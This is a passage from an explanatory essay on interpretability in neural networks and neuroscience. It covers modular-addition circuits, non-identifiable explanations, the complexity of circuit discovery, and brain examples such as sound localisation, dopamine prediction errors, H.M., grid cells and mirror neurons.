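score = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

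The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. With a single circle of small steps, though, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell the two apart reliably. The network used five circles, on which one step covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

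Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. Activity throughout the network rises and falls in regular waves as the numbers increase. Of the 512 units in the main hidden layer, 433 closely follow a wave of a single frequency. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the error fell by 70 per cent.

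These experiments are a kind of lesion study, but they are far more informative than disabling a chip's transistors one by one, because the hypothesis specified what to remove and what should happen next. One odd prediction was that most of the output was dispensable.

The account also revealed gradual learning that nobody could have detected from the network's answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on new pairs barely changed, but the researchers measured how well it would do with the five frequencies alone and found that the circular method was already taking shape. The sudden improvement came later, as training cleared away the memorised answers. Someone who had only watched the behaviour might have concluded that the network learned to add all at once.

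### How much the task gave away

The paper's list of contributions suggests that the first clue was the surprising regularity in the network's internal activity, which Tom Lieberum noticed. Neel Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Studying the sums alone would not have identified the method, because networks can do them in more than one way. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between symbols, can use algorithms that don't depend on these identities.

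But the researchers knew that the network was adding, because they had trained it to add, and this knowledge helped them find the waves in its activity. Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input marks 8 as the number after 7. The waves appear only when someone lists the symbols in numerical order. In a shuffled list, the same activity would look like noise. A careful analyst who didn't know the order might still discover that the symbols lie evenly spaced on circles, but it would be harder.

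Even then, the analyst could not be sure that the network was adding. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication modulo 113 breaks down into waves in the same way as addition, if zero is excluded. Multiplying the remaining 112 numbers is the same operation as adding modulo 112, with different labels on the numbers. So a network with 112 unlabelled symbols could be doing either, and no measurement of its weights would show which. Similarly, a slide rule works by adding lengths, and only its markings make it a device for multiplying.

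The mathematical tool, the Fourier transform, also suited the task. It breaks a pattern down into waves, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which built on this work, calls such transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Working upwards from the parts did reveal the network's algorithm, but the researchers already knew what the network computed, so this wasn't a case of finding out what an unknown system does.

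### Several explanations for one network

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain the insides of networks, often look for a circuit, a set of units and connections that can produce a certain behaviour without the rest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, which can each be 0 or 1, and six components:

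| Component | What it computes |
|---|---|
| 1 | *y* |
| 2 and 3 | *x* |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if *x* and *y* differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are on. Components 2 and 3 always agree, so they cancel out, and so do 4 and 5. The output therefore always equals *y*.

One explanation is that component 1 copies *y* and the other components do nothing. Another is that component 2 supplies *x* and component 4 computes whether the inputs differ, which together are enough to recover *y*. Both circuits give the right output for every input, and neither works if any part is removed. The network has five such circuits: component 1 alone, and any pair made up of 2 or 3 with 4 or 5.

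Lesions would not help to choose between the candidate circuits. Removing any one of the first five components from the whole network changes its output for some inputs, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that all five were necessary, even though component 1 can perform the task alone. One could adopt a rule of preferring the smallest circuit, but that rule would not be evidence that the other components do nothing in the intact network.

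Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the data cannot distinguish it from rival explanations. The lobster's stomach circuit had a milder version of this problem, because physiologists could in principle measure its settings directly. Researchers already know every setting in the six-part network and still disagree about how it works.

This example is artificial, but researchers who exhaustively searched very small trained networks found similar ambiguity. To test an explanation, they proposed an algorithm and guessed which activity held each of its intermediate results. They then ran the network on one input, copied in the relevant activity from a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Several incompatible algorithms passed this test perfectly on the same network. A single algorithm could also match several different parts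 of a network's activity equally well.

A unit's meaning can be ambiguous even when its role in the circuit is clear. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two switches is on, and the activity of one unit equals the number of switches that are on. If an analyst counts any activity as a "yes", the unit detects whether at least one switch is on, but if only the highest level counts, it detects whether both are. Either could be a sensible step in computing the answer, because "exactly one" means "at least one, but not both".

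When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, any of them may be enough for someone who wants only to predict or control the network, but the choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which procedure the network follows. The problem doesn't help the behaviour-first position either, because all the rival explanations predict the same behaviour. Researchers need some other way to choose, such as a preference for short explanations, knowledge of how the network was trained, or a description general enough to cover all the rivals.

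### How hard it is to find a circuit

Federico Adolfi, who co-wrote the reply to Buzsáki with David Poeppel, has studied a different obstacle: even if a network contains a neat circuit, finding it may take too long. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) wanted to test the widespread belief that full access to a network makes it easy to understand.

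They asked whether, for a given network and input, there is a circuit of no more than a certain size that produces the same output by itself. Answering this would require a shortcut, because there are too many possible circuits to try them all. Even 300 units can form about 10⁹⁰ different sets, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Their proof that no general shortcut is likely to exist goes by way of a well-known puzzle. Given a list of who knows whom at a party, are there *k* guests who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues showed how to turn any such list into a neural network with one unit for each guest, one for each acquaintance and two more. The network has a circuit of

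k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

units exactly when the party has a group of *k* mutual acquaintances. For four guests, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 units. Anyone with a fast method for finding small circuits could therefore solve the party puzzle quickly too, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can do that for every party.

Finding a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest is also hard. On the same assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest in percentage terms as one likes.

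*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions. Finding the smallest set of units whose removal changes an output is also hard, as is finding the units that every working circuit shares, and both remain hard in networks with few layers. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder than finding one that matches it on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why published circuits sometimes match a network on the tested inputs but fail on others.

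A computer can answer some questions about these networks quickly. It can list the units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, but this is much like measuring a tuning curve, which proved misleading on the microprocessor. It can also find a working circuit with at least one essential unit, although many of the other units in it may be unnecessary.

All the hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is both fast and correct for every network, including networks designed to be difficult, but leave open the possibility of a method that works on most of the networks people actually train. Finding the shortest delivery route is hard in the same sense, yet firms still plan decent routes. Adolfi and colleagues accept this and suggest translating some circuit problems into logic puzzles for which good software already exists. But they doubt that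 trained networks are generally easy cases, because current methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another.

Nanda and colleagues got round this difficulty in the network that adds by noticing a regularity and using mathematics that fitted it, instead of searching for the smallest circuit. This is consistent with Adolfi and colleagues' recommendation to look for methods that exploit extra knowledge about the network or the problem. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that, under certain assumptions, no procedure can reverse engineer every circuit, however long it runs, but gives examples of systems for which reverse engineering is possible.

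Adolfi and colleagues don't conclude from these proofs that the behaviour-first side is right, even though the required knowledge might come from psychology. They cite earlier work showing that theorists who start from behaviour face similar computational barriers. But the proofs do undermine the argument that understanding will follow once the data are complete. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved comparable results about finding circuits in nervous systems, which they represented as abstract networks. The problem stayed hard even when they assumed away many of the practical obstacles that neuroscientists face.

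### Deciding what to look for

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) proposes studying networks at several levels at once. It uses Marr's levels and adds one for the basic operations that make up a network's algorithms. Poeppel is a coauthor, and the proposal applies his side of the argument with Buzsáki to machines.

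Their example is a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The top level defines the task, which is to take a subject and a relation and supply the third item that makes a true fact. At the level of the algorithm, the model might raise the scores of all words associated with France, do the same for words associated with capitals, combine the scores and choose the highest-scoring word. The basic operation could be a lookup in a store of paired patterns, where recognising the first pattern in a pair produces the second. The lowest level specifies which layers of the network hold the pairs. Researchers can then test the prediction that those layers contain patterns that respond to "France" and raise the score of "Paris".

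Vilas and colleagues say that bottom-up researchers also make assumptions, but leave them unstated. These researchers must decide whether to examine single units or larger patterns, which inputs to try and what counts as a response. Vilas and colleagues also describe a study that found where a language model carried factual information, but the location proved a poor guide to where to intervene to change a fact. They think a step-by-step hypothesis about recall might have prevented the mistake. However, their own hypothesis was inspired by researchers who had looked inside language models, so it is an example of each approach informing the other.

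He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal, which they illustrate with Marr's cash register. They observe that interpretability researchers have mostly studied implementation and have given the computational level little attention. Their best example is deception. Before researchers can look for the circuit that makes a model lie, they need to define lying for a system that may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense, and data about its units cannot supply that definition. Neither paper shows experimentally that its approach succeeds more often than the alternatives.

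*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added that researchers should treat their unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to begin with single units, circuits, or patterns across many units, and then assume that the network is organised in whatever way their method detected. The evidence doesn't consistently favour any one choice. In some networks, how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. In others, researchers have found units that respond to a recognisable object and change the output in the expected way when altered.

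The advice fits the addition network fairly well. A researcher who described it unit by unit would have 512 wavy response curves and no obvious reason for them. The explanation became simple once the researchers described the network in terms of five frequencies, each spread over many units.

### The case for working upwards

Bottom-up researchers can answer some of this well, partly by improving their tests. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in image-recognition networks that come with a mathematical guarantee. They join a circuit to a copy of the full network, feed both the same input, and use software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any input within a certain range. Within that range, a tiny change to the image cannot make these circuits fail, as it can with circuits found by ordinary sampling. But the guarantee covers only whether a circuit reproduces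 the network's output, so all five circuits in the six-part example would pass.

They can also point to findings that carry over from one network to another. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined an image generator that had learned to do modular addition with pictures, and found the same waves and identities as in the transformer. This would be a strange coincidence if analysts had only imagined the circular method. But because the study used Nanda's analysis to look for this mechanism, it might have missed a different one.

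Results for less tidy tasks are mixed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six circuits from earlier research on language models preserved the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour was localised in them, and whether they contained superfluous parts. Circuits built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the standards to varying degrees. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work on one small network with one task.

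### How far brains are like this

Brains and trained networks share features that cause much of the difficulty in understanding them. Learning shapes both, so they may not divide their work into parts that a person would find natural. Both can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues compare two experiments. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. When researchers switch off part of a language model's attention, later parts sometimes make up for the loss. In both systems, the effect of a lesion depends on what the missing part did and how the rest of the system responds.

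Rival explanations will therefore probably remain for brains too, even if neuroscientists one day measure everything. There could be fewer than for an artificial network, because a brain has to save energy and fit inside a skull, which rules out any explanation that ignores those limits. Or there could be more, because real neurons follow no single known rule and chemicals alter their behaviour from moment to moment.

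The adding network differs from a worm in that its weights are enough to work out everything it does. Anyone who has them can run the network on all 12,769 pairs and record every answer. A worm's neurons produce behaviour only through a body moving in its surroundings.

The people who analyse a network also usually know what its training rewarded, which helps them work out what its parts are for. Neuroscientists have to infer what evolution and experience favoured, and much of their evidence comes from watching what animals do.

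## Discoveries that began with behaviour and discoveries that began with the brain

Krakauer and colleagues hold that experiments on behaviour show how an animal does something, while experiments on neurons test cause and effect. In their view, the behavioural work should usually come first.

If researchers use light to silence a circuit and a mouse stops reaching for food, they have learned that the mouse needs the circuit to reach. Papers often add that the circuit "underlies", "mediates" or "regulates" reaching, but these verbs, which Krakauer and colleagues call filler verbs, only restate the causal result. The experiment doesn't reveal the rules for reaching, which someone building a robot arm would need to know.

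In *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer told Rutt that neurons alone can explain some behaviours. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the tap stretches a muscle, sensory fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, and motor neurons there make the muscle contract. Anyone who sees this drawn on a whiteboard understands why the leg kicks. Krakauer doubts that a similar drawing could ever explain how someone understands the word "justice".

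*If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the argument that neuroscience needs behaviour probably seemed obvious to most psychologists, while neuroscientists began debating it at once. The complaint about verbs is fair. Whether behavioural work should come first is harder to judge because it depends on what happened in particular cases.

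### How owls and gerbils locate sounds

Krakauer and colleagues' best example is how animals tell where a sound is coming from. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. If the ears are a distance *d* apart and the source is at an angle *θ* from straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is roughly

time difference = d sin θ ÷ c

where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. For ears 0.2 metres apart and a source at 30 degrees, this is 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 343 seconds, or about 0.29 milliseconds. The formula ignores the fact that sound has to bend round the head. For a source directly to one side it gives 0.58 milliseconds, while allowing for the curved path gives about 0.75, the human maximum reported in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons mitigates their predisposition*.

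According to *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010), people and barn owls can both distinguish sounds about 2 degrees apart. For a person facing the source, a 2-degree shift changes the difference between the sound's arrival times at the two ears by only about 0.02 milliseconds, while a single nerve impulse can last a millisecond or more.

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure small differences in when a sound reaches each ear. In his scheme, a row of cells lies between the ears. The signal from the left ear enters at the left end and reaches the cells one after another, and the signal from the right ear does the same from the right end. The fibres act as delay lines, because a signal takes longer to reach cells further along. Each cell is a coincidence detector, which fires most when both signals arrive together.

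A sound from straight ahead reaches both ears at once, so the signals meet at the middle cell. If the sound comes from the right, the right ear's signal starts first and passes the middle cell before meeting the left's. For a source 30 degrees to the right, the right ear's signal takes 0.29 milliseconds longer than the left's to reach the cell where they meet. That cell is the most active, so its position indicates the direction of the sound.

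Biologists who knew of this scheme looked for delay lines and coincidence detectors in the barn owl, and Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found them in its brainstem. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anatomy and recordings alone, however extensive, would have led to such a good explanation.

Anatomists might have discovered how an owl's brain represents the direction of a sound without first studying the owl's behaviour. Someone who knew nothing about owls could trace fibres from the two ears and see that they enter a group of cells from opposite sides. If they then played clicks to each ear separately, some cells would respond most when the left click came slightly earlier, and others when the right click did. Anyone who knew the speed of sound and the width of an owl's head could work out that these cells indicate the direction of a sound.

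But this person would have needed a reason to vary the timing of the clicks by a few hundredths of a millisecond, and Jeffress had supplied one. The recordings also wouldn't show what the owl uses the information for. Comparing the sounds at its two ears can help an animal pick out one sound from background noise as well as find where it came from. Biologists knew that owls use sound to find prey because Roger Payne had shown that they could catch mice in complete darkness, and Konishi's group had played sounds to owls through earphones and watched which way they turned their heads.

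Jeffress's idea also drew on more than behaviour. Delay lines work only because nerve fibres conduct signals slowly enough for differences in length to matter, a fact he took from physiology.

Gerbils face the same problem as owls but seem to solve it differently. A gerbil's head is so small that a sound's arrival times at its two ears never differ by more than about 0.13 to 0.15 milliseconds. If gerbils used Jeffress's scheme, their cells should respond most strongly to differences within this range. *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model* describes recordings from gerbils and guinea pigs in which most cells responded best to differences at the edge of the animal's range or beyond. The cells also responded to a wide range of differences, so the position of the most active cell would be a poor guide to the sound's direction.

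Gerbils probably judge a sound's direction by how strongly the cells fire rather than by which cell fires most. A cell that responds most to a difference just beyond the gerbil's range fires more and more as a sound moves towards one side. Cells on the other side of the brain do the opposite, and comparing the two sides gives the direction.

Physiologists discovered this by recording from cells. Nobody could have discovered it by watching gerbils turn towards sounds, because both methods produce the same turn. Krakauer and colleagues are right that the physiologists needed a clear hypothesis to test, but the recordings showed that the hypothesis didn't fit these mammals.

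Researchers can't easily record from the relevant cells in people, so they used behaviour again to work out which method people use to locate sounds. If the brain relies on which cell is most active, a quiet sound should seem to come from the same direction as a loud one. If it compares firing rates between its two sides, a very quiet sound should seem closer to the middle, because neither side fires much. *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* reports that listeners heard softer sounds as closer to the middle. *Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* notes that researchers still debate whether any mammal uses Jeffress's scheme.

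### Dopamine and surprise

Psychologists had a theory of surprise long before neuroscientists found cells that seemed to signal it. In the 1960s Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after one signal, then added a second signal. In a version with food, a rat first learns that a light means food is coming. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food follows as before. When the rat later hears the sound alone, it behaves as if the sound meant nothing, even though food had followed it many times. Kamin called this effect blocking. It suggests that animals learn when an outcome surprises them, and the food didn't surprise the rat because it already expected food after the light.

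Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation in 1972, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to predictions that change from moment to moment. Their measure of surprise is the reward prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here *r(t)* is the reward received at time *t*, and *V(t)* is the total future reward that the animal expects at that time. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal raises its prediction when δ is positive, which means things have gone better than expected, and lowers it when δ is negative.

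Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this equation with recordings from monkeys. Wolfram Schultz had recorded from midbrain cells that release dopamine while monkeys learned to touch a lever after a light came on, in return for fruit juice. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, γ is also 1. The equation and the cells then agree as follows:

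| Event | Prediction error | Firing of a typical dopamine cell |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Brief burst |
| A light that has come to predict juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Brief burst |
| Juice arriving as predicted | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Predicted juice failing to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Drop below the usual rate |

The drop in firing is the most striking match. It occurs when the juice should have arrived, more than a second after the light, although nothing happens then that the monkey could see or taste. A physiologist without the concept of expectation would have trouble saying what the cell was responding to. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine cells behaved in these ways.

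The discovery that dopamine cells signal reward prediction errors came from combining a theory based on animal behaviour with brain recordings that had developed separately. Sutton and Barto based their algorithm on how animals learn. Schultz began publishing recordings from dopamine cells in 1986 without using the theory. Walker, in *Memory and the Brain*, reports that Peter Dayan realised the pattern Schultz had described was a reward prediction error.

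*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a blocking experiment in which Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine cells. The rats would normally have learned nothing about a second signal for a reward, because the first signal already predicted the reward. When the experimenters activated the cells at the time of the reward, the rats did learn about the second signal, as if the reward had surprised them. This intervention tested a step in an algorithm as well as a causal claim, so Krakauer and colleagues' division of labour between behavioural work and neural intervention is too sharp.

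### Recent challenges to the dopamine account

Several recent findings make the equation look incomplete, and some researchers think it is the wrong explanation. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured how hard mice with their heads fixed in place pushed against force sensors while waiting for a reward. Different groups of dopamine cells were active when the mice pushed forwards and backwards. Changes in force and licking fully accounted for patterns of dopamine activity that researchers usually attribute to prediction error, including the drop when a reward fails to arrive. Activating or silencing the cells changed how the mice moved but didn't affect their learning.

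That last result is hard to reconcile with Steinberg's. Dopamine cells may do both jobs, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning*. Either way, Bakhurin and colleagues' findings cast doubt on one of the best-known successes of careful behavioural measurement, but they also support the demand for it, because earlier experimenters may have missed small movements that coincided with the surprise.

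Another challenge concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), mice learned that a short tone meant sugar water was coming. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while those that waited about ten minutes needed only 8.8, so both groups learned in about the same total time. The usual models assume instead that, over a fixed period, mice that experience more pairings will learn more. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

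Defenders of the prediction-error account could set a different learning rate for each group, since the equation doesn't specify one. That would fit the results but not explain why the learning rate is proportional to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues prefer a theory in which an animal looks back after a reward to see what preceded it. The Transmitter traces this theory to a 2022 study by Huijeong Jeong and colleagues.

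Other researchers have found dopamine signals for prediction errors that don't involve reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine is critical for learning about events that bring no reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes a dopamine signal in mice that strengthens repeated actions whether or not they lead to anything good. These findings would extend the idea of a prediction error well beyond reward.

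The original account has also gained support. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a study that found dopamine drives learning through prediction error, not simply by making a reward seem more valuable. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments in mice by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard. The group activated cells that connect to dopamine cells from the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. This caused a burst in the dopamine cells, followed shortly by inhibition. The dopamine cells were in effect subtracting the earlier signal from the current one, which is roughly what γV(t + 1) − V(t) requires. They did this even in mice that hadn't had the training.

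The group's preprint, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, reports a further test in which the researchers silenced part of the striatum in six trained mice. Dopamine cells then responded less to a smell that predicted a reward and more to the reward itself. The equation implies this result if the animal loses its prediction, because the reward then becomes a surprise. Mesa quotes Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, who proposed the backward-looking theory, as saying that the results do not "totally rule out" his theory.

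Uchida's group worked out how a circuit could perform part of an algorithm, but they knew which algorithm to look for because Sutton and Barto had written it down. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to improve the prediction-error account greatly or abandon it. The account has already led to decades of precise experiments, so a behavioural theory can help neuroscientists even if it turns out to be wrong.

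### Slow movement in Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease often move slowly. In 1960 Oleh Hornykiewicz and Herbert Ehringer found very little dopamine in the brains of people who had died with the disease, and doctors soon began giving patients levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine. The drug often helps them move, at least for a time. These discoveries started with brain chemistry, and patients benefited although nobody knew why a lack of dopamine slowed movement.

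Patients may have moved slowly to avoid mistakes, as most people do when threading a needle. Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer tested this in 2007. They asked patients and healthy people to reach for targets within a required range of speeds until they had made 20 movements in that range. The patients were as accurate as the healthy people at each speed, so they had no need to slow down to avoid mistakes. But they took more attempts to make 20 movements that were fast enough.

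The researchers concluded that the patients could move at normal speed but had less implicit motivation to do so. On this view, people unconsciously weigh the effort of moving fast against the benefit, and the disease makes the effort count for more. Krakauer told Rutt, more strongly, that patients move slowly "because they want to". That phrase could mislead, since the patients haven't decided to be slow and most would be glad to move faster.

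The human experiment led to similar experiments in mice. Panigrahi and colleagues found cells in the striatum whose activity varied with how vigorously a mouse moved. When they suppressed activity there with light, the mice moved less vigorously. Krakauer and colleagues accept that this is an ordinary causal experiment, but argue that interpreting it fully requires the idea of motivation that came from the work with patients.

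The mouse experiment by itself shows that activity in the striatum affects vigour. It can't distinguish an animal that is less willing to make an effort from one whose muscles receive a weaker command. The human experiment makes reduced willingness the more likely explanation, but patients might also need more attempts because they find it harder to produce a fast movement reliably.

More recent evidence from healthy people fits the idea that motivation affects speed. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (Korbisch and Ahmed, 2026), people reached for targets that had a 0, 33, 66 or 100 per cent chance of bringing a reward. They moved faster when a reward was more likely. When they learned the outcome while still moving, they briefly sped up after good news and slowed down after bad news, by amounts that depended on how surprising the news was. The experiment didn't measure dopamine,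 so it doesn't show that dopamine causes these changes in speed.

### What surgery revealed about H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy, and removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had fewer seizures afterwards but could form almost no lasting memories of what happened to him.

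This is one of the most important discoveries that began with the brain, because no theory had predicted the result. But the operation alone would have shown only that a man had become very forgetful. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test but did extremely badly on a memory test. He could remember much of his early life, repeat a short string of digits straight after hearing them, and keep a number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him.

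Milner then asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Most people find this difficult at first but improve with practice. H.M. also learned the skill, improving over three days even though each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

Such results persuaded most researchers that memory is not one faculty. Some psychologists had already distinguished brief memories from lasting ones, but few had expected a person to lose the ability to remember new events and still learn new skills. Neural evidence changed psychology's categories here, as Buzsáki thinks it should, but the conclusion depended on which psychological tests Milner chose.

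The games that failed on the damaged microprocessor show that damage can impair one task and spare another even when the two do not depend on separate systems. The evidence from H.M. is stronger because researchers tested him on many tasks over decades and compared him with other patients. In 1969 Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described K.F., who could repeat only one or two items immediately after hearing them but could still form new long-term memories. This pattern is the reverse of H.M.'s, so it is unlikely that H.M. kept his digit span just because it was an easier test.

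Animal experiments also show how much depended on the task. Researchers tried to reproduce H.M.'s condition by removing the same brain areas from monkeys, but the monkeys could still learn which of two objects hid food. It took about twenty years to find a better test. In the version Mortimer Mishkin used in 1978, a monkey saw an object once and later had to choose a new object over the familiar one. Monkeys with large lesions did badly on this test, although they could learn the earlier task slowly over many trials, perhaps as H.M. had learned to trace the star.

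For decades, researchers knew more about H.M.'s abilities than about his brain damage. Scoville estimated that he had removed about 8 centimetres of tissue on each side, but scans in the 1990s showed that it was closer to 5 and that part of the hippocampus remained. H.M. had also lost tissue next to the hippocampus, so researchers couldn't tell from his case alone which structure mattered for which kind of memory.

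### Cells that fire in certain places

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells in 1971 while recording from the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Of the 76 cells they reported, 8 fired only or mostly when the rat was in a certain part of the platform and facing a certain way. Dudhabhate and Costa suggest that the match between place cell firing and an animal's position may be the only one in neuroscience as striking at first sight as the match between dopamine and prediction error.

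To notice a place cell, a researcher has to measure where the rat is, but doesn't need a theory of its behaviour. Showing that the cell responds to place was harder, because a rat in one corner also smells certain things, sees certain objects and tends to make certain movements. Experimenters rotated the landmarks and found that the locations where place cells fired often rotated too. When they removed some of the landmarks, many cells kept firing in the same places, so the cells weren't simply responding to one sight or smell.

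The larger conclusion, that the hippocampus contains a map, depended on older work in psychology. In 1948 Edward Tolman argued from the behaviour of rats in mazes that they form a "cognitive map" instead of learning only a series of turns. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel used his phrase as the title of their 1978 book on the hippocampus. To test whether rats need the hippocampus to find their way, Richard Morris and colleagues put rats with hippocampal damage in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. The rats had trouble learning where the platform was but could swim to one they could see. They could still swim and evidently wanted to get out of the water, so the damage had affected their ability to learn a place.

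The discovery of grid cells is the best evidence for starting with the brain. May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their colleagues in Norway recorded from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, while rats ran around looking for scattered crumbs. In 2005 they reported that a single cell fired at many places, which formed a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. The pattern was clear only in a large enough enclosure.

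Nothing in Tolman's experiments suggested this pattern, and it is hard to think of a behavioural experiment that would have. The rats didn't have to solve any problem, and the researchers needed little more than electrodes and a camera that tracked the animal. The finding concerns how the brain represents space, which in Marr's scheme belongs to the algorithmic level. Krakauer told Rutt that there are few good examples of researchers working out an algorithm by starting with neural tissue, but this discovery comes close to being one.

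The discovery of grid cells isn't a complete example of learning about cognition from neural data alone, because a regular firing pattern doesn't show what the animal uses it for. One hypothesis is that grid cells help animals track their position from their own movements, as a person might when crossing a dark room. In 2018 Gil and colleagues reported that mice with disrupted grid patterns were worse at this. To find this out, they needed a behavioural test designed to separate tracking one's own movements from following landmarks.

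Later work showed that "place" may be too narrow a description. Dmitriy Aronov, Rhino Nevers and David Tank trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick and release it when the pitch reached a target range. In 2017 they reported that some cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, including cells that acted as place or grid cells when the rats moved around. These cells had seemed to be about space partly because researchers had for decades mostly studied them in animals that were running about.

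### Mirror neurons

In 1992 Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues in Parma reported that some cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, fired both when the monkey picked something up and when it watched a person do so. These cells became known as mirror neurons. Many researchers took them as evidence that monkeys and people understand others' actions by activating the cells they would use to perform those actions themselves.

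Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments didn't test whether the monkey understood anything. The experimenters knew that mirror neurons fired when the monkey grasped food, and called this activity an intention to grasp. When the same neurons fired while the monkey watched someone else grasp food, the experimenters concluded that it had recognised the same intention. But a monkey might see a hand close on a peanut and prepare a similar movement without knowing why the person wanted it. It might also understand the action using other parts of its brain, with the mirror neurons responding afterwards.

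Saying that a neuron understands an action attributes to one part of an animal something that only the whole animal can do. Philosophers call this the mereological fallacy. Krakauer compares it to saying that an air sac in someone's lungs is breathing.

The defenders had better neural evidence than this summary suggests. In 2001 Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues reported that some mirror neurons fired even when a screen hid the end of the movement, provided the monkey had seen food placed behind the screen, so those cells responded to more than the sight of a hand touching food. But showing that they help a monkey understand actions would require a separate test of understanding. For example, researchers could let a monkey watch someone reach behind one of two screens, reward it for working out where the food was, and silence its mirror neurons on some trials. If it made more mistakes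 on those trials but could still see and move normally, the claim would have real support.

Krakauer and colleagues say the evidence from patients doesn't support the theory, and cite a 2009 review by Gregory Hickok. Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reached a more moderate conclusion in 2022. After reviewing studies of brain scans, patients and brain stimulation, they thought that areas with mirror neurons probably help people distinguish simple features of an action, such as the type of grip, but don't help them infer why someone is doing it.

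The discovery of the cells has held up, and starting with the brain was a good way to find them. Researchers went wrong by drawing a conclusion about understanding before testing it. Place-cell researchers had also been quick to give the cells they studied a psychological role, but they tested the idea by damaging the hippocampus in rats and watching them try to find their way.

### Whether the examples are representative

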